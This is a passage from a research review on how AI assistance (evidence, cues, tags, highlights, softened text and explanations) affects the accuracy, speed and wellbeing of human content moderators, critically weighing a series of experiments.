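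A later wave of experiments, with about 470 people per condition, supports that reading. By then the participants had more experience of checking facts, and unassisted they were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate, and showing them evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unassisted people, 90.5% when they saw evidence and 88.9% when they saw all four.

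These later results are probably more relevant to a platform employing professional reviewers, because its reviewers are practised too. They give stronger support for hiding the verdict on hard cases than for adding evidence. Paying people a bonus for accuracy had a similar effect to practice. Unassisted accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%, and evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. People offered the bonus still over-relied on the AI when shown its reasoning and verdict, so lack of effort probably does not fully explain the over-reliance.

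One reason to expect evidence to keep its value in moderation is that reviewers may have no way to find it themselves. Everyone in the DeepMind experiments could search the web, so the assistant saved them a search they could have done themselves, and practised people had learned to do it well. But a reviewer whose screen gives no access to the author's history can't find an earlier comment, however skilled they are. The comment "Norfield born and bred" would be as useful to a reviewer with ten years' experience as to a new one.

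### Cues about what an earlier judgment missed

An AI can point to the one thing a previous judgment probably overlooked, instead of showing everything it found. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to do this and tested it on a task close to moderation. The test used DICES, a collection of about 1,300 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, with safety ratings from a large and varied group of annotators. Guo and colleagues treated the ratings of one demographic group, Asian millennial women with a degree, as the earlier judgment and the majority vote of all the annotators as the correct answer. The two agreed on 84.7% of the conversations.

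Training rewarded the model for cues that helped predict the correct answer when the earlier judgment was already known. A cue about profanity would therefore earn little if the group nearly always spotted profanity, while a cue about something they tended to miss would earn more. The most useful cue was "promotes or condones violence".

In the experiment, 232 crowd workers in the United States each judged whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic in 28 conversations, seven under each of four conditions, in random order. They were right 60.9% of the time when the new model gave them a cue with an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time with no cue, 48.2% with only another AI's prediction of "toxic" or "not toxic", and 48.0% with cues from an existing method, which picks out patterns such as explicit insults without considering what the earlier judgment missed.

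The gain of 11 points is large and statistically clear, but the baseline is strange because it is about the same as the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Guo and colleagues say all participants saw the earlier judgment, and copying it would have scored about 85% on typical conversations. Elsewhere, however, they say the no-cue group relied solely on their own judgment, and the paper's example of that group's screen shows only the conversation and the questions.

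Even if the participants never saw the earlier judgment, 49.8% is very low. They may have understood "toxic" differently from the DICES annotators, since the question on the screen did not define the word. In one example, they had to judge a reply saying that you can recognise a neo-Nazi by "their looks and their behavior". Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is toxic. Or the selected conversations may have been unusually hard, although the researchers report sampling them at random.

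The result for the bare prediction is even harder to explain. The model that made the predictions was about as accurate on the dataset as a statistical model that combined the earlier judgment with the new cues and reached 87.8%. If the test conversations were typical, people must have rejected many correct predictions; otherwise, the experiment may apply only to an unusual set of hard cases. To find out, we would need to know how accurate people were when the prediction was right and when it was wrong.

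Adding the cues to the earlier judgment improved the statistical model's accuracy by only about 3 points, from 84.7% to 87.8%, while people improved by 11 points. People were therefore probably doing more than correcting the earlier judgment's blind spots. The cues may have shown them what to look for in a long conversation, or what the annotators had counted as toxic. Either would help a confused crowd worker more than a professional reviewer who knows the policy. The experiment is good evidence that a cue can be more useful than a bare prediction, but it isn't a reliable guide to how much a moderator would gain from one.

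It also leaves open which part of the cue had the effect. The paper says the new model's cues came with an excerpt and an explanation, but mentions neither for the older method's cues. Some of the 13-point difference between them could therefore come from presentation rather than from the training that targeted what the earlier judgment missed. Those misses may not all have been mistakes. *DICES Dataset* (2023) says more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating. A platform using this method would want to train it on labels from its own policy experts instead of a majority vote.

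### Evidence to check, or a verdict to accept

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without more information, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The maze is an ideal case because checking a route is much faster than finding one.

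Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results and classify the explanation in each by whether it let people check the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, which include a study that highlighted words in toxic comments, they found no clear benefit of this kind from the explanation. However, they classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits.

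The theory explains the main DeepMind result well. Someone who sees that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg can judge the sentence without trusting the AI. If they see only a verdict, they have nothing to check and can only accept or reject it. Evidence can also be sound when the verdict is wrong, for example if the AI found the right quotation but misread it. This would explain why showing only the evidence did no harm on the sentences the AI got wrong.

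But people can over-rely on an AI even when they are able to check its answer, as those who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict did. Si and colleagues found something similar when they showed people both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, these people were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. They also spent slightly longer on each claim, so they probably did read the passages, but the explanation may have influenced how they understood them.

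Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic picture in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 crowd workers an AI's verdict and confidence score on eight claims, with two evidence documents they could click to open. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Some people also saw a written explanation. In all groups, people said they used the evidence more often than the AI's verdict, and they accepted 73% of the correct verdicts but only 36% of the wrong ones. Explanations did not change how much people relied on the AI, but they did make people less thorough. Of those who saw an explanation, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who did not.

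So people can resist a wrong verdict when evidence is one click away, but the task made this easier than it would be in moderation. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research, so they could reject a verdict without finding the right answer. They also had up to five minutes per claim. Because everyone saw the verdict and had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show what would have happened without one or the other.

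The moderation experiment by Guo and colleagues partly fits the theory. The prediction alone did not help, while a cue with an excerpt gave people something to check against the conversation. But people could also have checked the older method's cues, such as the presence of insults, and those did not help. A cue apparently has to be relevant to a mistake the reviewer would otherwise make. The successful cues also contained more than evidence, since "promotes violence" is an interpretation and strongly suggests an answer. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether reviewers should see evidence alone, but more about the value of tying an interpretation to particular words.

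### When the evidence is context, history or precedent

Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as a maths puzzle, and tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding whether something is beautiful. Applying a policy usually involves both kinds of task. The pigeon case, with its exception for jokes about one's own group, raises several questions, and evidence can settle some better than others.

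| Question | Evidence an AI could fetch | How far it settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post compare people to animals? | The post itself | Almost completely |
| Is the author from Norfield? | "Norfield born and bred", from an earlier comment | Almost completely if found, but not finding it proves little |
| Is the author joking? | The thread, including how others replied | Partly |
| How have reviewers decided similar posts? | Past cases and the reasons for them | Only if the cases match on the facts that matter |

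The results from fact-checking should carry over best to the first two questions. Even there, evidence may settle a question in only one direction. In the maze, a route that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong, not that there is no way through. Similarly, an empty search for comments about Norfield doesn't show that the author is an outsider. An evidence-only display should therefore tell the reviewer what the AI searched, so that they don't take a failed search as proof that there was nothing to find. This is a real risk, because Si and colleagues found that people were much less accurate when the retrieved passages lacked some of the facts they needed.

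Several studies have measured how often seeing the surrounding conversation changes people's judgement of a post. For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two groups label 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and only one group saw the context. Context changed the label of 13 comments, nine to toxic and four to acceptable. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) covered 10,000 posts. Seeing the previous post usually made no difference, but when it did, it more often made the post seem less toxic. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) reports a larger effect for tweets. The share that annotators called abusive fell from 18% to 10% when they could see the whole preceding thread.

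These studies measured whether labels changed, not whether they became more accurate. They also used broad samples of posts, most of which are easy to judge without context. Context probably matters more often in a queue of ambiguous posts. But if it changes only a minority of decisions, displaying the full thread every time would make reviewers read a lot of text they don't need. It would be better to show the one or two messages most likely to affect the decision, with the rest a click away.

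Volunteer moderators on Reddit already look for this kind of evidence. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) surveyed 110 of them and found that they leave the review queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history and past moderation decisions. Reddit's newer web interface can show the conversation and the user's history beside a reported post, but the mobile app, which 72 of the 110 used, lacks these panels. According to *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), evaluations of outside moderation tools have also found that moderators need an author's history to make informed decisions.

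Unlike a quotation about vitamin C, account history can shift a reviewer's attention from the post to the person. Moderators interviewed for *AppealMod* (2023) looked for signs of good behaviour when users appealed, and used their history to judge what they had intended. One moderator contrasted a long-standing, active account with one whose history was all about ivermectin and whether Covid vaccines are fake. Using history this way may be reasonable when deciding whether to let someone back into a community, but it is less reasonable when the rule is about what a post says, because a user with an unpleasant history can write an acceptable post. In the pigeon case, an AI should show the comment about being born in Norfield, because the exception depends on it, and leave out the author's old arguments about vaccines.

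Precedents are becoming easier to supply. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that extracts the meaning of a post, finds similar past cases and decides by a vote among them. In tests on comments from three Reddit communities, 87% to 90% of the comments it flagged were labelled as violations in the dataset, and it caught 90% to 92% of all labelled violations. A standard language model with a few examples in its prompt scored 65% to 71% on both measures. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) also tests models that receive past cases and the decision on each, normally the five cases whose text is most similar to the new post.

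Both papers tested models without human reviewers, and a display that works for a model could mislead a person. A precedent includes a verdict, so if the five most similar posts all compared some town's residents to vermin, and moderators removed all five, a reviewer who sees them has in effect seen a recommendation to remove the pigeon post. Posts with similar wording can also differ in ways that matter. Outsiders may have written all five, for example. A safer display might pair the closest post that reviewers removed with the closest one they kept, and state the fact that decided each. The reviewer could then check which fact holds for the new post.

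## Marking the post: highlights, tags, policy text and altered versions

An AI can mark the post itself with highlights or tags, put the rule's text beside it, or show an edited version. Reviewers can check most of these displays against words already in front of them. In experiments, tags that named the role of each phrase saved professional reviewers time and made crowd workers more accurate, while policy text and randomly placed marks did neither.

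### Policy text and tags at Snapchat

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few experiments with professional reviewers. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators, none of them new to the job, each judged 2,400 English posts. Of these, 800 had no explanation, 800 had a generic explanation (the policy rule that the post supposedly broke) and 800 had a structured explanation. For "immigrants are parasites", the generic explanation was a long sentence about dehumanising comparisons with insects. The structured one tagged "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

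| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who got clearly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who got clearly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanation consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |

The generic explanation had no detectable effect on review time. The structured explanation cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 7.4%. That saves about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts, which would otherwise take roughly five hours. Allowing for sampling error, the true saving is probably between 12 and 33 minutes. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate that platform moderators process 600 to 800 items a day. At that rate, structured explanations would save each moderator 13 to 18 minutes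 a day, or less if many of the items are images and videos.

Generic explanations probably failed because these moderators already knew the policy. The experiment therefore can't show whether policy text helps a new reviewer, or an experienced one in the week after a rule changes. 80% of the moderators looked at the text only when in doubt, so keeping it one click away seems sensible.

All three moderators who became slower with tags had seen them in their first block of posts. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that moderators needed time to get used to the posts, which came from a research dataset and which 48% of the moderators said differed from their usual work. That would slow people down in whichever setting came first. The researchers varied the order, so this should not have biased the average much. Two of the nine moderators who started with tags still got faster. But a platform that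 tests tags only in their first few days may underestimate their benefit.

Neither kind of explanation measurably changed accuracy, even though the researchers had planted errors in some of the explanations. In each setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation suggesting they did, and another 10% broke a rule but had the wrong explanation. The errors were subtle. In one harmless post, a woman quoted an insult about women and told the speaker to shut up. The researchers deleted the tag that marked "shut up" as rejecting the insult and left the other tags in place.

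This result is only somewhat reassuring, because 90% of the posts broke a rule. A moderator who removed everything would have scored 90%, and the best score without explanations was only 92%. The harmless posts are a better test because the AI got the decision itself wrong on them. The moderators made about 2,000 judgments on such posts in each setting, enough to rule out a large rise in wrongful removals but not a small one. Only one post in ten had this kind of error, and a queue of hard posts could contain many more.

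Calabrese and colleagues used tags from people because they wanted to know what correct explanations could do, and the best available model scored only 53% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and false tags. The 22 minutes are therefore what a platform could gain from tags that are right about 80% of the time. Moderators still complained about inaccurate tags, but 84% preferred the structured explanations and 8% the generic ones.

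The experiment did not test highlights without tags, so we can't tell whether the moderators benefited from the names on the tags or just from colour that drew their eyes to the right words.

### Tags compared with random tags

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) used a control that helps with this question. They recruited 100 native English speakers through the crowd-work site Clickworker, and each person judged about 63 posts as hate speech or not. The posts came from a dataset of both open and veiled abuse, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed.

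A model trained on examples tagged by GPT-4o added the tags. Intent tags marked the purpose of a phrase, such as to threaten, belittle or make a hostile comparison. Group tags marked mentions of a group of people, whether neutral or insulting. A third display showed the model's estimated probability that the post was hateful. Each display also had a random version, which marked randomly chosen words or showed a random number instead of the probability.

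| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Helpfulness of marks (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random version of intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random version of group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Confidence score | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random confidence score | 67% | 33.7 | – |

(The paper's text gives 30 seconds for group tags, but its table of results gives 34.12.)

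Random tags are a useful control because marking a post can change people's behaviour, whatever the marks mean. Colour may make people read the post twice, or suggest that somebody has already found something wrong with it. Random tags have these effects too, but carry no information. People who saw random tags did no better than people who saw the post alone, so the 12-point gain from intent tags must come from which words the model marked and how it labelled them.

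People rated the random tags 2.5 to 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness even though the tags were meaningless, so a platform that surveys its reviewers and gets a 3 has learned very little.

People also failed to recognise meaningful confidence scores, rating the real ones 3.08 out of 5 and the random ones 3.12. They were somewhat more accurate with the real scores (71% against 67%), so the scores may have helped a little without people noticing. Still, like the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, this result is a reason not to rely on a percentage to make reviewers careful.

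Group tags barely helped, which makes sense because mentioning a group breaks no rule. "Norfield lot" would get the same group tag even in a post praising the town's lifeboat crew. An intent tag describes how a post treats the group, which is mostly what hate speech rules are about.

For the same reason, an intent tag nearly gives away the AI's verdict. A reviewer who sees "threat" on a phrase knows how the AI classified the post, and a post with no intent tag looks as if the AI has cleared it. People with intent tags scored 79% overall, while the model's own classifications were right 70% of the time, so people probably did more than copy the model. But Carvallo and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for posts with correct tags and posts with incorrect ones, so the tags could have lowered a₀, people's accuracy when the AI is wrong, despite the overall score.

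### Why tags saved time in one study and cost time in the other

The Snapchat moderators were 1.34 seconds faster with structured tags, while the crowd workers were about 6 seconds slower with intent tags than with the post alone. Experience probably explains part of the difference. The moderators knew what "dehumanising comparison" meant and had 800 posts to get used to the tags. The crowd workers had 63 posts in all and had to learn the categories as they went.

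The crowd workers also had more to gain from stopping to think. On their own, they were wrong on a third of the posts, so a tag often gave them a reason to reconsider, which takes time. A professional who would have reached the same decision anyway can use the tag to find the important phrase sooner. The Snapchat moderators also knew the researchers were timing them.

Finally, the crowd workers may have spent some of their extra time rating the tags rather than reading them. The test screen asked people to rate how helpful the marks or scores were, and the paper reports no such ratings for people who saw the post alone. People who saw a confidence score took 5 to 7 seconds longer per post, even though a score takes only a moment to read. If most of that time went on the rating, it is fairer to compare real tags with random ones, because people rated both. People were 5 seconds faster with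 real intent tags than with random ones. Some of that difference may be time they lost puzzling over the random tags, so it doesn't prove that intent tags would speed up real work. But it means the two studies may not disagree.

Together, the studies suggest that good tags will make experienced reviewers slightly faster on familiar posts. Accuracy is more likely to improve among less experienced reviewers, or on posts that are hard to read.

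### Highlights, edited posts and distress

An explanation can also affect how reviewers feel. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Among respondents, 77% reported exposure to hate speech, almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores that suggest clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored about the same as those who saw it less often. A survey can't show that the material caused the distress, since a distressed person may also find more posts upsetting. But the pattern is a reason to find out whether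 a different display would make the work easier to bear.

*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared highlights with counterfactuals, which are versions of a post edited just enough to reverse the AI's verdict. For the pigeon post, a counterfactual might replace "Like pigeons" with "Like clockwork" and show that the AI would then keep the post. The reviewer learns which phrase the verdict depends on, but not why it matters or whether an exception applies.

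The 283 participants, all US crowd workers, each judged 12 tweets that a model had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech about Covid. Only six of the tweets were hateful according to the dataset's labels. The researchers had picked tweets that the model was least sure about, so the task resembled a queue of hard cases. One group saw only the tweet and the AI's verdict, another also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model, and a third saw a counterfactual, which is an altered version of the tweet. The researchers wrote the counterfactuals by hand because automatic tools produced versions that made no sense or strayed too far from the original.

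The paper reports that people were significantly more accurate with highlights than with counterfactuals (d = 0.34, calculated much like Hedges' g). But its printed averages are 47.6% and 46.5%, and the spread of individual scores is about 10.6 percentage points. Those figures give an effect of only about 0.10 (1.1 divided by 10.6), which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Either the averages or the reported effect must be wrong, so the study is not good evidence that highlights improve accuracy. Both averages are also below the 50% that someone would score by accepting all 12 flags.

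The result on distress doesn't have this problem. Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness, fear and anger, before and after the task. Their combined scores, on a scale that spans 24 points, rose by 3.4 points when they saw the tweets without an explanation and by 1.7 points when they saw highlights.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, the comfort comes from reading less, which would be a poor trade-off on tweets like these, because half of them were not hateful and a reviewer often has to read the sentence to find that out. Similarly, the Snapchat moderators said that even with tags, they sometimes had to read the whole post to understand how somebody was using a marked expression.

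Counterfactuals had a different side effect, which the researchers call stereotype activation. Participants rated their agreement with three statements critical of China or of people in Asia before and after the task. On a five-point scale, agreement rose by an average of 0.19 points among people who saw counterfactuals and 0.10 among those who saw no explanation. The researchers suspect that the edits contributed, because some of the edited tweets were still insulting. In one case, deleting the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" was enough for the model to clear a tweet that went on to call Chinese people losers. Reviewers who take the edited tweet as an example of acceptable speech will learn the wrong policy.

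This measure of stereotyping is crude, though. Two of the three statements are about the Chinese Communist Party, and someone can agree that the party spies on innocent people without holding a stereotype about Asians. The score also counted rises in agreement but not falls, so people who wavered between two answers would raise it.

### Differences between Asian and non-Asian reviewers

About half of the participants were Asian, so Nguyen and colleagues could check whether the explanations were harder on people the tweets might target. Among people who saw counterfactuals, discomfort rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for the others. Asian participants were also faster with counterfactuals, taking about 21 seconds per tweet compared with 29 for the others. With highlights, the two groups showed no clear gap in discomfort. Stereotype agreement rose more among non-Asian participants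 than Asian participants (0.17 points against 0.08), but that difference was only borderline significant.

If these differences are real, a platform that measures only speed has an incentive to give anti-Asian posts to Asian reviewers, who would finish sooner but feel worse. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this and suggest that a platform that has to use counterfactuals could send such posts to reviewers of other races. But that would mean assigning work by race, and it could also reduce accuracy. When Calabrese and colleagues asked the Snapchat moderators why they were sometimes unsure in their regular job, the most common reasons included slang and a lack of cultural context. Reviewers from the targeted group are more likely to have that context. It would be simpler not to use counterfactuals, since Nguyen and colleagues found no clear benefit from them.

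These findings are tentative. With five measures, three displays and two groups of people, there were about 30 possible comparisons, and one or two of those would look significant by chance. Most of the reported differences only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The participants were also crowd workers who saw 12 tweets, so the results are weak evidence about people who read hundreds of posts a day for years. Platforms still have reason to check whether a display that is fine for reviewers on average is harder on some of them.

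### Softening the post

Designers can also try to protect reviewers by changing the text they read. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 80 people in South Korea. Their average age was 24, and 11 had moderated an online community. Each participant judged 100 comments on news articles, half of them hateful.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments, with the targets and offensive phrases highlighted. The second group saw a grey box over each target. The third group saw milder versions of the offensive phrases, which GPT-4o had written and the researchers had selected. The fourth group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words. The researchers added similar marks and changes to the harmless comments, so that participants could not identify the harmful comments by the marks alone.

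| | Highlights only | Target covered | Phrases softened | Both, with originals a click away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived severity of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Fall in mood score (scale from −24 to +24) | 10.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Rise in fatigue score (scale from −28 to +54) | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
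| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

The changes made the comments seem less hateful, but every group finished more tired and in a worse mood, with no significant differences between groups. Yet 75% of the people who saw softened phrases agreed that the softening had protected their wellbeing. Reviewers can't know how tired a different screen would have made them, so even questions about wellbeing need a comparison group.

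Park and colleagues offer two reasons why milder text didn't help. People who saw softened phrases spent 44% longer on the task than those who saw highlights, so they were exposed to slightly milder material for longer, and they also had to work out what the commenter had really written. The group with covered targets fits the first reason, since it was no slower than the highlights group and its mood and fatigue worsened the least. But it also deleted the fewest hateful comments. With only 20 people in each group, all of these differences could be due to chance, and a session of under half an hour can't show whether softening would help over months of work.

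Softening did not significantly reduce accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule out a true difference of about seven percentage points in either direction. People who saw softened text deleted a higher share of the hateful comments, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The interviews show that covering the target of a comment can hide the fact that decides the case. One comment blamed women for the country's downfall, and a participant explained that she would not have called it hate speech if it had been about criminals. Softening a comment can hide a slur that breaks the rule by itself. Looking back over their decisions, some participants wanted to delete comments they had kept, often ones in which covering or softening had hidden a slur. One participant had dealt with the uncertainty by imagining the worst and deleting many comments. Kath and colleagues describe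 a similar problem in AI summaries, which can clean up a toxic post and remove the evidence against it.

Letting people reveal the original solves much of this but removes much of the protection. Of the people who had the option, 85% said seeing the original wording helped them decide, while only 35% said the option protected their wellbeing. Half of those interviewed had used it frequently because they could not judge the altered text. Park and colleagues also point out that, in an appeal, the post's author will defend the words they wrote, while the reviewer may have judged different ones. A reviewer should therefore see the original before making a final decision, at least on an appeal.

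Altering images has had similarly weak results. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 crowd workers to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, either in colour, in greyscale or blurred. Neither change reduced negative mood, anxiety or intrusive memories of the images. People who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the hidden details, much as people in the Korean study tried to guess the original words. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and about 70% chose the unaltered images. Those who chose greyscale or blur fared no better, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

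Lewitzka and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with professional moderators by Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan. The moderators had more positive feelings after two weeks with greyscale images, but fewer after two weeks with blurred ones, which they found frustrating. Neither change reduced their negative feelings. All the moderators had worked with unaltered images first, so they may have expected greyscale to help. Greyscale is easy enough to offer as an option, but a platform shouldn't count on it to protect its staff.

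### Explicit and implied abuse

When abuse is explicit, a tag can point to the offending words in the post. The reviewer still has to work out how the author is using those words, because people also quote insults to reject them, or joke about their own group. The most useful tag on an explicit post may be one that counts against removing it. In the Snapchat experiment, deleting a single such tag was enough to make a harmless post look like a violation, although every remaining tag pointed to words that were in the post. An AI that looks only for evidence of a violation would routinely omit such tags. On the pigeon post, the AI should tag "Norfield lot" as the target and "like pigeons" as the comparison. It should also tag the possible exception for jokes about one's own group, with a link to the author's earlier comment.

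Plain highlights are enough for explicit abuse when one unmistakable slur settles the case. Softening the post's wording is a poor choice for reviewers, because the exact words often decide whether the post breaks the rule. It makes more sense for people who need to know roughly what a post says but don't have to rule on it, such as a manager deciding which team should review it.

Implied abuse may contain no offensive words. Suppose somebody in the seaside town writes: "Funny how the bike thefts start the week the Norfield coach arrives." Highlights could mark "bike thefts" and "Norfield coach", but neither phrase is abusive. The abuse is in the suggestion that people from Norfield are thieves. An intent tag across the whole sentence, such as *accuses a group of crime*, makes that suggestion explicit. Intent tags are the best-supported way of marking such posts, since the 12-point gain came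 from a dataset that includes veiled abuse. A sentence of free text can also spell out the suggestion. In *BiasX* (2023), explanations of a post's implied bias helped crowd workers recognise subtle abuse, particularly when experts had written them.

But a reviewer can't check an interpretation as easily as a marked slur. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated language models' explanations of hate speech about 4 out of 5 in English and French. But when a model had misclassified a text, its explanation tended to include irrelevant or excessive detail, and explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. An AI that reads too much into the comment about the coach could produce a convincing tag for an abusive meaning the author never intended. Showing the reviewer the evidence for the interpretation would help, such as an earlier comment in which the same author called people from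 Norfield thieves.

Some implied abuse depends on a code, such as a number or an emoji that only certain users understand. The Snapchat moderators said that unknown words, symbols and slang were among the main reasons they were unsure how to judge a post. A short note on what the code means and who uses it that way would probably help more than a tag. Softening the comment about the coach would not help, because its wording is already mild.

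## Choosing how much to say: too thin and too complex

When a post only implies abuse, a tag may not be enough. The AI then has to put the meaning into words, and the designer has to decide how much it should write. In one experiment, naming only the group that a post attacked slowed people down almost as much as a full explanation did, without making them more accurate. In another, long explanations made people more confident that the AI was right but no better at judging whether it was. A useful explanation gives the facts that decide the case, in a form the reviewer has time to check.

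### Four kinds of detail

"More detail" can mean at least four things, and a designer can change each without changing the others.

| Kind of detail | A little | A lot | What can go wrong with a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Compares people from Norfield to pigeons." | A paragraph making the same point | Reviewers skim it, or take its bulk as a sign of quality |
| Number of factors | The phrase "like pigeons" | The phrase, the photo, the time of posting, the author's record and the number of complaints | Reviewers overlook the factor that decides the case |
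| Technical depth | "Animal comparison" | The weight the model gave each word, and how it combined them | Reviewers study the model instead of the post |
| Granularity | "Violation" | Separate verdicts on the text, the photo and the account | Reviewers treat matching verdicts as proof |

Too little detail leaves the reviewer with nothing to check, but a short explanation isn't necessarily thin. "The author is from Norfield: see this comment" is only a few words long, but it gives the fact a reviewer needs to decide the pigeon case. A hundred words about why dehumanising language is harmful would be thin, because none of them would help a reviewer judge this post.

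### A group name compared with a full explanation

*BiasX* shows what a very thin explanation does. In its experiment, 454 US crowd workers acted as moderators and judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy. Ten were subtly toxic, such as a remark that a woman should let one of the boys carry something heavy. The other ten looked toxic but were harmless, such as a furious, sweary complaint about rain. The researchers chose the hard posts from a classifier's mistakes, keeping those that at least two of them thought had a clear answer.

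One group of participants saw no explanation. A second saw only the name of the demographic group that the post supposedly targeted, as identified by GPT-3.5. A third saw that name and GPT-3.5's explanation of the stereotype the post implied, or of why the post was harmless. The fourth saw the same kind of text written by the researchers, whom the paper calls experts.

| | No explanation | Group name only | GPT-3.5 text | Expert text |
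|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per post | 10.6 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Found the task mentally demanding | – | 56% | 41% | 41% |
| Explanations correct on the subtle toxic posts | – | – | 60% | 100% |
| Gain over no explanation on those posts | – | – | +2.4 points | +7.2 points |
| Two-way accuracy on those posts | – | – | 56.4% | 64.1% |

The group name is only a word or two long, so reading it can't account for the four extra seconds. The researchers think people spent that time working out what the name meant for the post, which would also explain why more of them found the task demanding. A label such as "women" implies that something is wrong, but the reviewer still has to find it. The label also hints that the post is harmful, because harmless posts were labelled "N/A". Carvallo and colleagues' group tags had a similar effect, adding about seven seconds per post and almost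 nothing to accuracy.

The last two rows of the table probably use different measures of accuracy. Participants chose one of four labels, from "allow" to "block". Two-way accuracy measures only whether they chose from the correct pair, either the two milder labels or the two stricter ones. By this measure, people did 7.7 points better with expert text than with GPT-3.5's. The gains over no explanation, 7.2 points for expert text and 2.4 for GPT-3.5's, come from a chart and differ by only 4.8 points. The chart therefore probably used another measure, perhaps whether people chose exactly the right label. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If expert text did add 7.2 points to two-way accuracy, people without explanations scored about 57%, and GPT-3.5's text did not help them.

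GPT-3.5 is outdated, and a current model would probably explain more than six of those ten posts correctly. The findings about how people used the explanations are more likely to still apply. Without help, 60.3% of people failed to flag a post that stereotyped transgender people. GPT-3.5 explained that post correctly, and its text raised accuracy by 20.5 points, about as much as the experts' text did (18.4 points). On another subtle post, GPT-3.5 described the content as harmless, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. These are only two posts, but they suggest that the model's text did worse overall because it was sometimes wrong, rather than because it was badly written.

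People didn't seem to notice the difference in quality. About 77% of those who saw GPT-3.5's text said the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those who saw expert text.

Participants misjudged more than a third of the subtle toxic posts even with expert explanations that were always correct. Some participants may have understood the explanation and disagreed with it. Several of the posts are jokes, and more liberal participants scored higher, so accuracy partly measures agreement with the researchers about what counts as offensive. The researchers wrote the expert explanations and checked the labels, so the experiment can't show what happens when a well-written expert explanation is wrong.

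A platform would also have to pay for the extra time. At 4.4 seconds per post, full explanations would add about half an hour to a day of 400 posts. Professional reviewers may need less extra time, since the Snapchat moderators got faster with tags, but it makes sense to reserve full explanations for posts whose meaning isn't obvious.

### Length and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations help people judge an AI's answers. The test involved 179 crowd workers, as part of a larger study of 301. Each saw an AI's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with no reasons and were about nine words long. Others came with a short explanation, typically 24 to 34 words, or a long one, typically 64 to 115.

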